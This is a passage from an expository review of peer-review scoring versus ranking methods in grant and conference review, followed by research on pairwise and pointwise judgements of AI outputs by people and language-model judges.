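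Tamblyn and colleagues also conclude that ranking reduces bias, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the first phase, women received ratings about 0.15 standard deviations lower than men with similar citation records. In the rankings, the gap was about 0.09 and no longer statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the one in the ratings. In the second phase, early-career applicants did worse by about the same amount under both methods. The study shows that ranking made reviewers agree more, but it had no independent measure of the applications' quality, so it cannot show whether CIHR funded better research as a result.

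### Score first, then rank

*A new approach to grant review assessments* (Gallo, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping scores as well as rankings. Scores show whether a proposal is good enough to fund and allow comparisons between panels. A short ranking then separates the best proposals.

In 2020, a panel run by the American Institute of Biological Sciences tried using both scores and short lists of preferred proposals. It had 28 proposals and enough money to fund about three. The reviewers discussed every proposal and scored it from 1.0 (best) to 5.0. After scoring closed, each reviewer privately listed the six proposals they most wanted to see funded. Six was twice the expected number of grants, and limiting the list spared reviewers from ranking weak proposals that had no chance of funding.

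Reviewers' scores often conflicted with their rankings. A reviewer may have changed their mind after the discussion, or may have scored each proposal against others of its own kind and compared different kinds only when ranking.

To combine the two, Gallo and colleagues used a model that Pearce and Erosheva (2022), in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores*, had developed, the *Mallows–Binomial model*. Each proposal j has a quality p_j between 0 and 1, where lower is better. If scores run from 0 (best) to M (worst), the probability that a judge gives the score x is

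P(x) = (M choose x) × p_j^x × (1 − p_j)^(M − x)

so the expected score is M × p_j. Putting the proposals in order of p_j gives the *consensus ranking*. The probability of a judge's own ranking depends on d, the number of pairs that the judge puts in the opposite order to the consensus:

P(ranking) = e^(−θd) / ψ(θ)

The parameter θ measures how closely judges follow the consensus ranking. At zero, every ranking is equally likely, and at high values nearly every judge gives the consensus ranking. The term ψ(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model assumes that a judge's scores and ranking are independent given the p_j and θ, so their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. The estimates of the parameters are the values that make all the data most probable.

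Gallo and colleagues give an example with three proposals, here called A, B and C, and 16 judges who score from 0 to 4.

| Judges | Scores for A, B, C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0, 1, 3 | A, B, C |
| 7 | 1, 0, 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 3, 0, 3 | B, A, C |

B comes first on average score, with 0.44 against 0.81 for A and 3 for C, even though 14 of the 16 judges ranked A first. The model resolves this conflict.

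1. Suppose the consensus is B, A, C. The scores fit best when each p_j is the average score divided by 4, which gives 0.20 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.75 for C. But 14 judges have then reversed a pair, and the best value of θ is only 0.73.
2. Suppose instead that the consensus is A, B, C. Now p_A may not be higher than p_B. The best the model can do is to give both the same value, 0.16, which makes the scores about a third as probable as before.
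3. Only two judges have now reversed a pair, and θ rises to 2.77. The rankings become more than 40 million times as probable.
4. Multiplying the two factors makes A, B, C the clear winner. Orders that put C anywhere but last do far worse.

The model therefore gives A a score just above B's. That seems sensible, since the judges see little difference in merit between the two but most would fund A first.

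On the real panel, the rankings broke two ties in the average scores, for seventh and eleventh place, and changed the order of four other proposals in the middle of the list. The same three proposals came top with or without the rankings, so if the funder had money for three, as in the past, the rankings would not have changed which proposals it funded. They did lower the estimated probability that the leading proposal was the best, from 99.7 per cent based on scores alone to 58 per cent.

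The model has no terms for a judge's severity or spread of scores, so it treats a harsh judge's scores as random error. This matters little when everyone on a panel scores nearly every proposal, but a conference whose reviewers score separate batches would need a model that accounts for these differences. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the panel's reviewers could see the average scores when they made their rankings. If a ranking partly repeats the scores, the model counts the same information twice.

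Gallo and colleagues accept that reviewers can manipulate rankings as easily as scores, for example by agreeing to support each other's favourites.

### Fitting average scores to reviewers' rankings

A simpler way to combine the two formats is *isotonic regression*, which adjusts a set of scores to match a given order while keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. If three papers have average scores of 7, 5 and 6, but the given order ranks them first, second and third, the last two scores both become 5.5. A and B ended up with equal values in the Mallows–Binomial example for the same reason.

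*From Authors to Reviewers* proposes taking the order from reviewers' rankings. Each reviewer ranks only a few papers, so the method first combines their rankings into a single list. Papers that never lost a comparison form the top tier. The organiser removes them, forms the next tier from those that never lost to another remaining paper, and repeats. Within a tier, average scores decide the order. Isotonic regression then fits the average scores to this list, and the final score is halfway between the fitted score and the original average.

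A simulation modelled on ICML 2023, with 6,538 papers, gave the following typical errors in the estimated quality.

| Reviewers' severity | Average scores | Adjusted with rankings |
|---|---|---|
| No differences | 0.589 | 0.614 |
| Between −2 and +2 points | 0.850 | 0.752 |
| Between −3 and +3 points | 1.077 | 0.888 |

Rankings helped when reviewers differed greatly in severity and did slight harm otherwise. Real conferences may be closer to the second case, because the standard deviation of reviewers' severities was about half a point at NeurIPS in 2014, compared with about 1.15 points for severities spread evenly between −2 and +2.

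The tiers also bring back the batch effect. A mediocre paper may never lose, and so reach the top tier, if its reviewers otherwise saw only weak papers. About 1,000 of the simulated papers reached the top tier by never losing, for various reasons. Using half the original average reduces this effect. *From Authors to Reviewers* presents the method as an illustration that has no theoretical support yet, and it needs testing on real reviews before anyone relies on it.

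### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know their papers better than any reviewer but have a reason to exaggerate their quality. Asking an author to rank their own papers limits the exaggeration, since they cannot put them all first. The Isotonic Mechanism, which Weijie Su proposed in 2021, asks authors with several submissions to rank them, then uses isotonic regression to adjust the review scores to agree with that ranking.

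Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, asked authors to rank their own submissions just after the deadline of a conference with 18,535 authors. They told the authors that the answers would not affect any decision, and received 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers. The rankings predicted review scores only weakly. Authors' top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 on a ten-point scale, and their bottom-ranked ones 4.50. For 42 per cent of authors, the bottom-ranked paper scored at least as high as the top-ranked one.

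The researchers tested the mechanism by picking one review of each paper at random, adjusting its score, and comparing the result with the average score from the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the average squared error by 19 to 23 per cent, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings. The true percentage reduction is probably larger, because the measured error includes errors in the other reviews, which the adjustment could not remove.

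Two things make this result less impressive. Conferences average three or four reviews, so their scores have less noise to remove than a single review does. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, which sets out the theory, also reports that the gains are largest when scores are noisy and authors have many papers.

The other problem is that even a random ranking can reduce the error. If an author has two papers and a coin toss decides their order, the scores will conflict with that order half the time, and the mechanism will then replace both scores with their average. This helps whenever the gap between the scores is due more to noise than to quality. With the variances found at NeurIPS in 2014, a coin toss would reduce the squared error of single reviews by about 4 per cent. The reduction is larger when papers by the same author are more alike than papers in general. Some of the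 measured gain therefore comes from averaging and doesn't depend on what authors know.

There is better evidence that authors' rankings of their own papers are informative. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, by Su and Su, reports that the papers authors had ranked highest received on average twice as many citations over the next 16 months as those they had ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked highest by their authors. The pattern held among papers with similar review scores. Authors may also promote their favourite papers more, so the citations do not measure quality alone.

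### Whether authors would rank honestly

An example with two papers shows why an author might rank them honestly. The author expects one to score 8 and the other 4. Ranking them truthfully leaves those scores unchanged, but reversing the order makes both 6. The total is 12 either way, but an author for whom each additional point is worth more than the last, because the highest scores bring talks and prizes, will prefer 8 and 4 to 6 and 6.

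But if the conference accepts every paper that scores above 5.5, the truthful ranking gets one paper accepted and the false one gets two. The argument for honesty then fails, because a point that takes a paper above the cut-off is worth much more than a point further up. Real conferences have something close to a cut-off, so the objection is serious, and several discussants raised it when the experiment appeared in a statistics journal.

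They also objected that authors may favour a paper on which they are first author, or one whose success would help a student find a job. Another objection was that the theory treats the ranking as a single event, whereas conferences take place every year and authors can learn which false rankings work. In the 2023 survey, only 59 per cent said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted.

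In their reply, *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that incentives in real use are more complex than the theory assumes. They argue for using the rankings first where little depends on them, such as in deciding which papers get extra attention. In *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2026) propose using them to help choose prizewinning papers, where more depends on the rankings, though only for a few authors.

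Fairness is also a concern, because the scores of authors with many papers improve most. Only 24 per cent of the authors at ICML 2023 had more than one submission, but 77 per cent of the papers had at least one such author. Splitting long lists into blocks by topic, and adjusting each block separately, made the gains more even and kept the overall improvement at about 21 per cent.

*You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* proves that, within the class of mechanisms it considers, authors will be truthful only if the questions amount to pairwise comparisons of their own papers, so asking them for scores would not work. Wang and Shah's theorem is a reason to ask reviewers, who have less to gain, for scores as well as comparisons.

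### Applicants who review each other

In *distributed peer review*, everyone who applies for funding or telescope time also reviews some of the competing proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. Each proposal can get many more reviews than a panel could provide, but the reviewers have an interest in the result.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, tried this in 2024 alongside its usual panel, on a call for interdisciplinary projects in the humanities and social sciences. *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that applicants each read four or five proposals and scored them on a nine-point scale, and that each of the 140 proposals received about ten reviews. The foundation dropped the highest and lowest scores for each proposal and averaged the rest.

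The applicants' scores selected ten proposals and the panel selected eleven. Three proposals were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Nobody yet knows how the projects will turn out, so neither list can be treated as correct. The applicants' list was also not very stable. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the submitted reviews at random, on average only 5.5 of the ten winners were selected again.

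Differences between reviewers' average scores explained 20.0 per cent of the variance in the scores, and differences between proposals explained 8.9 per cent. The remaining 71 per cent was disagreement about particular proposals and other error, which suggests that correcting scores for reviewers' severity, or replacing them with rankings, would help only a little. With ten reviews per proposal, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.70 between the average score and quality, and knowing every reviewer's severity exactly would raise it only to 0.74.

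Centring each reviewer's scores would not help. By the condition given earlier for random batches, when reviewers read four or five proposals each, centring helps only if severity accounts for at least 24 per cent of the variance.

Rankings do not stop applicants from marking down their rivals. An organiser can avoid giving reviewers proposals that compete closely with their own, or reward reviewers who agree with the others. The US National Science Foundation tried rewarding agreement with bonus points, which raised concerns that reviewers would aim for the consensus instead of saying what they thought.

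### Where rankings affect decisions

Astronomy has gone furthest in using rankings. The ALMA radio observatory in Chile allocates observing time by distributed review, and its reviewers rank the proposals they receive. Butters and colleagues note that applicants found most of the comments helpful. When reviewers could see each other's ranks and comments, only 15 per cent changed their own. These results do not show whether ranking selects better observations than scoring would.

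CIHR's programme lasted four years. Gallo and colleagues report that committees at ZonMw, the Dutch health research funder, rate each proposal for quality and relevance, then use a grid of the two ratings to rank the proposals. Such a ranking is derived from the scores, so it still depends on how severely the raters scored. UK Research and Innovation has tried distributed review for AI fellowships and more than halved the time to a decision.

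At machine-learning conferences, authors' rankings have begun to affect peer review. ICML 2026, which received 26,600 submissions, invited authors with several papers to rank them. It then compared each paper's average review score with the score from the Isotonic Mechanism. When the two differed widely, the conference alerted the area chair, who could reread the reviews or find another reviewer. Area chairs could see the size of the difference but not its direction, so they could not tell whether the authors thought the paper was underrated or overrated.

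This design gives authors some reason to be careful. Isotonic regression raises one paper's score only by lowering another's, so an author who wants a second look at a score that seems too low also draws scrutiny to one that may be too high. Participation was optional, and authors who declared all their papers equally good left the scores unchanged.

Weijie Su, who invented the mechanism, helped run the policy, so an evaluation by others would be valuable. In May 2026, Su and colleagues wrote that a randomised experiment was under way at the conference and that they expected to report the results later that year.

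## Comparison and scoring of AI outputs, by people and by language models

AI developers need judgements of quality to find out which of two systems gives better responses and to use as feedback for training the next system. People provide some of these judgements, and language models provide many because they are faster and cheaper. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) identifies the same two uses for language models that choose between two texts.

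### Why human feedback became pairwise

Developers often turn judgements into a *reward model*, a program that gives a number to any response. If people have rated the responses, the reward model can learn to predict the ratings. If they have compared two responses to the same prompt (the question or instruction), the reward model learns by minimising

−ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b))))

where r_a is its number for the preferred response and r_b its number for the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a neural network supplying the scores. It gives a number to every response, including those that nobody has judged.

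Comparisons are also easier to collect. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives the example of a poem in the style of Shakespeare about roses and a lake. Few people could say whether it deserves 5 or 6 out of 7, but most could pick the better of two such poems. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats a common view that people agree with each other more when they compare outputs than when they rate them, because comparing is simpler.

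The formula contains only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't train the reward model to compare responses to different prompts.

### When ratings and comparisons conflict

Bansal and his co-authors tested whether ratings and pairwise comparisons give the same preferences. They took pairs of responses that a small model, Alpaca-7B, had written to the same prompt. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated each response from 1 to 7, and other workers chose the better response in each pair or marked the two "equal". OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did both tasks too. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences.

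| Ratings and comparisons gave | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The study found that the formats disagree about 60 per cent of the time, but in most of those cases one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Where both formats produced a winner, the winners were opposite in 34 per cent of cases for people and 38 per cent for GPT-3.5, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. When ties are common, counting them can change such figures a great deal. *MindTailor* (2026) quotes an earlier study in which people agreed on 63 per cent of pairs when a tie was one of the answers, and on 81 per cent when the researchers left ties out.

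Much of the conflict between people's ratings and comparisons may have nothing to do with the format, since 13 workers did the rating and 13 others did the comparing. Bansal and colleagues also checked single workers' comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7 per cent, and by the same rule the ratings and comparisons in the table agree on 63 per cent. Two groups of three should agree with each other more often than one worker agrees with a group, so the format may have had some effect, but probably a much smaller one than the 60 per cent figure suggests.

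GPT-3.5's ties have a different cause. Its comparison instructions did not allow a tie. The researchers asked about each pair once in each order and recorded "equal" if the model chose a different output the second time. This happened for 47 per cent of the pairs, close to the 50 per cent that random choices would produce.

A newer model, GPT-4, still gave conflicting verdicts on about half of a smaller sample. The researchers also asked for two ratings with both responses in view. These conflicted with the separate ratings on 58 per cent of 500 pairs, so showing responses side by side may matter as much as the type of answer requested.

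The conflict can carry over into training. Bansal and colleagues fitted one reward model to GPT-3.5's ratings and another to its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each new prompt. When people compared the responses with those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca won 33.9 per cent of the time without a reward model, 39.2 per cent with the one based on ratings and 45.1 per cent with the one based on comparisons. When people rated the responses instead, the reward model based on ratings raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.0 points and the one based on comparisons raised it by 4.3.

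The researchers conclude that each testing method favours the system trained with the same method. With 553 prompts, however, a win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so only the comparisons suggest that one system is better, while the ratings show no real difference.

### Where language models did better by comparing

*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both formats on emotional reactions to news. People in the UK had rated how Facebook news posts made them feel. Language models were given a post and a profile of the person, and either predicted the rating from 1 to 7 or chose which of two cases would produce the stronger reaction. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ordered the same way as the people's own ratings.

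| Method | Calm or activated | In control or not | Negative or positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, scores | 68.3 | 70.6 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.4, comparisons | 70.1 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, scores | 68.5 | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparisons | 70.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Five models, comparisons | 70.6 | 75.2 | 78.5 |

Shi and colleagues report that when a panel of five models compared outputs and single models scored them, comparing beat scoring by 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points. When the same model did both tasks, the gain from comparing was between 0.0 and 4.2 points.

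Even this test gave pairwise comparison an advantage. Each case took part in at least 60 comparisons but received only one score from each model, so random errors were more likely to cancel out in the comparisons. Tied scores counted as half right, which also put scoring at a disadvantage because a scale with few steps produces many ties. As with the GCSE essays, the extra judgements could explain the gain even if seeing two items together had no benefit. The task was also to predict someone's feelings, which is quite different from judging quality.

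Ties had a much larger effect in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), where a language model had to pick the better of two responses. On 7,000 pairs, its scores tied 59.8 per cent of the time and its comparisons 3.9 per cent. Comparing the responses instead of scoring them raised the share of correct decisions from 60.5 to 80.6 per cent. If a tie counts as half right, these figures imply that, excluding ties, the scores were right about 76 per cent of the time and the comparisons about 82 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from pairs with tied scores. The paper likewise attributes much of the problem to coarse scores, since the model could often tell the responses apart.

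Weak models may gain the most from comparing outputs instead of scoring them. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites a study in which a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, marked essays by learners of English. Its agreement with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.021 when it scored essays directly and 0.633 when it compared them. This measure penalises marks that are too high or too low as well as marks in the wrong order, so some of the gap may come from how harshly the model scored.

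Some apparent evidence for comparisons over scores is confounded because the two methods were used to judge different qualities. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 90 per cent of comparisons of how relevant answers were, and on 86 per cent of scores for how faithful answers were to their sources.

### Scores that change with the language

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had language models and reward models rate the same responses to the same prompts in 23 languages, using professional translations. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by about half a point between languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic scored highest, while English, French and Italian scored near the bottom. In general, the models gave higher scores in languages with less text on the web, partly, it seems, because they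 were less certain about those languages.

Yet the evaluators usually put the better response first in every language, with accuracy often above 90 per cent. This is because both responses in a pair were in the same language, so the shift raised or lowered their scores by the same amount and didn't change which scored higher. An assessor's severity has the same effect when one person judges both items. The reward models scored each response separately, and their accuracy was calculated from the same scores that shifted, so the study doesn't show that comparing responses improves judgement. It also doesn't show whether a model could fairly compare a Hindi response with an English one.

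The shift matters when a developer applies one cut-off to every language. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off at the overall median and found that acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. In one example, the prompt was a loaded question, "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" One reward model correctly gave the higher score to the response that challenged the premise, in both English and Ukrainian. But the worse response scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

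A separate cut-off for each language would help, but people can mix languages. When Hindi content was put inside English wording, a language detector labelled 44 per cent of the prompts as English, so the more lenient English cut-off applied to them. The acceptance rate rose from 50 to 75 per cent.

### Irrelevant features and unstable choices

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether style could change which of two responses a language model prefers. They rewrote the response the model had ranked lower to sound more assertive, use more words or flatter the user, then had the model judge both responses again. The preference changed in about 35 per cent of cases when the model compared the responses, but in only 9 per cent when it scored them separately. The figures were similar for all three changes of style and all four models.

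However, stable scores are not always a good sign, since an assessor who gives every response a 6 will never change a preference when the style changes. In another test, the researchers used pairs of responses that followed all their instructions equally well and differed only in style, so a tie was the right answer. The models gave identical scores to between 85 and 93 per cent of these pairs, but called only 2 to 7 per cent of them a tie when comparing the two responses directly, although the instructions allowed ties. The experiment with rewritten responses had no known right answer, and the rewriting may have improved some of the responses.

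Insensitive scoring is probably not the whole explanation. Tripathi and colleagues also took responses that broke some of their instructions and made them sound more assertive. They report that such features can help worse responses win comparisons. A confident tone may stand out more when another response is there for comparison.

In Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models judged the same pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. The models also scored each response 50 times on a ten-point scale, and the average scores of the two responses in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other.

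The instability of repeated choices is real occasion noise, but it doesn't show that scoring is more reliable. Yagubyan deliberately chose 29 pairs of good responses that were close in quality, with average scores above 9, so the scale had little room to separate them. An average of 50 scores is also bound to look steadier than a single choice. Repeated choices between equally good responses should split about evenly, so acting on one verdict is risky. In this experiment, the majority verdict needed 11 repetitions on average to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the verdict of all 50.

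### Order effects and favourite numbers

The usual remedy for order effects in comparisons is to show each pair in both orders, as Bansal and colleagues did. Yagubyan reports that one model preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. This figure is hard to interpret because the order varied at random and Yagubyan uses the same count of wins for "A" to measure both order effects and changes in the model's choice. If "A" is always the same response, the count doesn't measure order effects. If "A" is whichever response came first, a model that consistently chose the same response would seem to switch half the time.

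Order can also affect absolute scores, because an assessor who sees only one response still reads the possible scores in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six models a list describing each score from 1 to 5. They rearranged the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position, which means a model unaffected by the order would have chosen each position 20 per cent of the time. When judging summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31 per cent of the time and the score listed first 12 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose all five almost equally often.

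On 15 to 41 per cent of the prompts, rearranging the list changed which response scored highest, so it did not simply raise or lower all the scores together. Xu and colleagues recommend averaging scores over a few random orders. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did.

Other details of the form affect scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o changed between 20 and 24 per cent of its scores when the list of scores ran from 5 down to 1. Adding a sample answer worth 5 points changed about 46 per cent. A sample answer gives the model useful information, though, so some of the new scores may have been better.

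Language models are also biased towards particular numbers. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked small models to rate summaries on five-point scales with different labels. On a scale from 2 to 6, Llama models tended to answer 4 and Qwen models 2. The table shows the correlation between one Llama model's coherence scores and people's.

| Labels on the five-point scale | Correlation with people |
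|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.38 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.31 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.26 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.43 |

Related models lean towards the same numbers, so Fujinuma subtracted part of a smaller model's tendency to give each number from the larger model's. This raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.44 for a Qwen model. Organisers can also try several scales on a sample that people have marked. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models' scores agreed most closely with people's on a scale from 0 to 5, but this may not hold for other models and tasks.

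Ties are easier to reduce if the organiser can see the probability that the model gives to each possible score. If p_k is the probability of score k, the organiser can use the average

Σ k × p_k

instead of the most likely score. A model that gives 60 per cent to a 6 and 40 per cent to a 7 then scores the response 6.4, while one with 90 per cent on the 6 and 10 per cent on the 7 scores it 6.1. Shi and colleagues use such an average in the scoring model that they trained on the comparisons.

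### Choosing the reference model

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of systems. Twenty-two systems make 231 pairs, so popular tests compare each system only with one reference model, which leaves 21 pairs. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the reference on 750 prompts and measured how closely the resulting ranking matched the ranking from all 231 pairs.

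With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling ability, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.82. Very weak models also made poor references. The correlation with a ranking based on people's votes ranged from 0.32 with o3 as the reference to 0.58 with the best reference.

A reference that nearly always wins, or nearly always loses, does little to distinguish the systems compared with it. If two systems differ by half a logit in the Bradley–Terry model, they win 56 and 44 per cent of the time against a reference halfway between them, but only 6.0 and 3.7 per cent against one that is three logits better than their average. Detecting the smaller difference reliably takes about five times as many prompts. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so those results could not separate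 those other models.

Even with a good reference, some prompts don't help to distinguish two systems, because both get the same result against it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55 to 45 per cent advantage requires 617 prompts on which the two systems' results differ. With o3 as the reference, results differed on only 45 per cent of prompts, so 1,372 prompts would be needed in total. The highest share for any reference was 61 per cent, for o3 Mini, which would still require 1,012 prompts, more than the 750 in the test.

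Using one reference also assumes that choices are consistent. If system A beats the reference and the reference beats system B, the test ranks A above B without comparing them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite studies in which language models' choices were not consistent in this way, so B might win a direct comparison. They suggest comparing all the pairs when there are no more than three systems. Otherwise they recommend a reference of middling quality, unless the organiser has an obvious choice, such as the current version of a product.

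### Why the studies disagree

The results look less contradictory because a tie meant something different in each test. In both *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* and Tripathi and colleagues' test with responses of equal quality, scores often tied and comparisons rarely did. Ties were missed opportunities in the first study, where the task was to find a better response, but they were correct in the second, where the responses were equally good by design. Comparisons lead a judge to pick a winner based on a slight difference, which helps when the difference is real and does harm when it is only a matter of style.

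Results from pairs of nearly equal quality exaggerate how often a judge would change its verdict on ordinary work. Yagubyan's pairs were almost equal, as were many in Bansal and colleagues' study, where the same small model had written both responses. Allowing ties is not enough to prevent this, since the models in Tripathi and colleagues' study rarely declared one. An organiser can instead record a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order of the responses.

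The results also depend on the judge, and all the judges named in these studies now have successors. Bansal and colleagues used mainly GPT-3.5, Tripathi and colleagues used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, and Yagubyan used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their figures of 47, 35 and 13.6 per cent apply to those models and may be too high for current ones. The scoring experiments by Li and colleagues and by Fujinuma have the same limitation. Shi and colleagues tested more recent models and found only a small advantage for comparing.

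Some of the findings don't depend on the judge. A shift that affects both responses equally cancels out when they are compared, and comparisons with a reference model that always wins can't distinguish between the systems it beats. Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B and found the same pattern of scores across languages, but those models also have successors, for which the pattern may not hold.

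### Partial credit for mathematics

Some tasks need a score regardless of which format is more accurate. A safety filter has to accept or reject a single response. A teacher marking a mathematics exam has to decide how many points an incomplete proof deserves, and knowing that it is better than another student's proof isn't enough to determine that.

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four language models mark 224 answers by high-school students to 14 mathematics problems. The models received a reference solution and a scheme that gave points for each step. The best model gave the same mark as an expert for 38 per cent of the answers, whereas a second person did so for 82 per cent of a sample of 50. The models' marks differed from the expert's by two points or more on 26 to 49 per cent of the answers, while the second person's marks never differed by that much.

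The models did better on solutions that other language models had written to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert on 68 per cent of those, compared with 38 per cent of the students' answers. A developer who tests a marking program only on AI-written work would overestimate its accuracy in schools. The models tested, including GPT-5.2, are no longer the latest, so newer ones may do better.

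Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini's mark was wrong by at least two points. In 26 of them, the main problem was how heavily to penalise an error, and Gemini often gave credit for reasoning that was not there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. If a model's marks are too high by the same amount on every answer, a school can have teachers mark a sample to find that amount and then subtract it. But if the model misses gaps in only some answers, subtracting a constant will make its correct marks wrong, and teachers will have to check the answers themselves.
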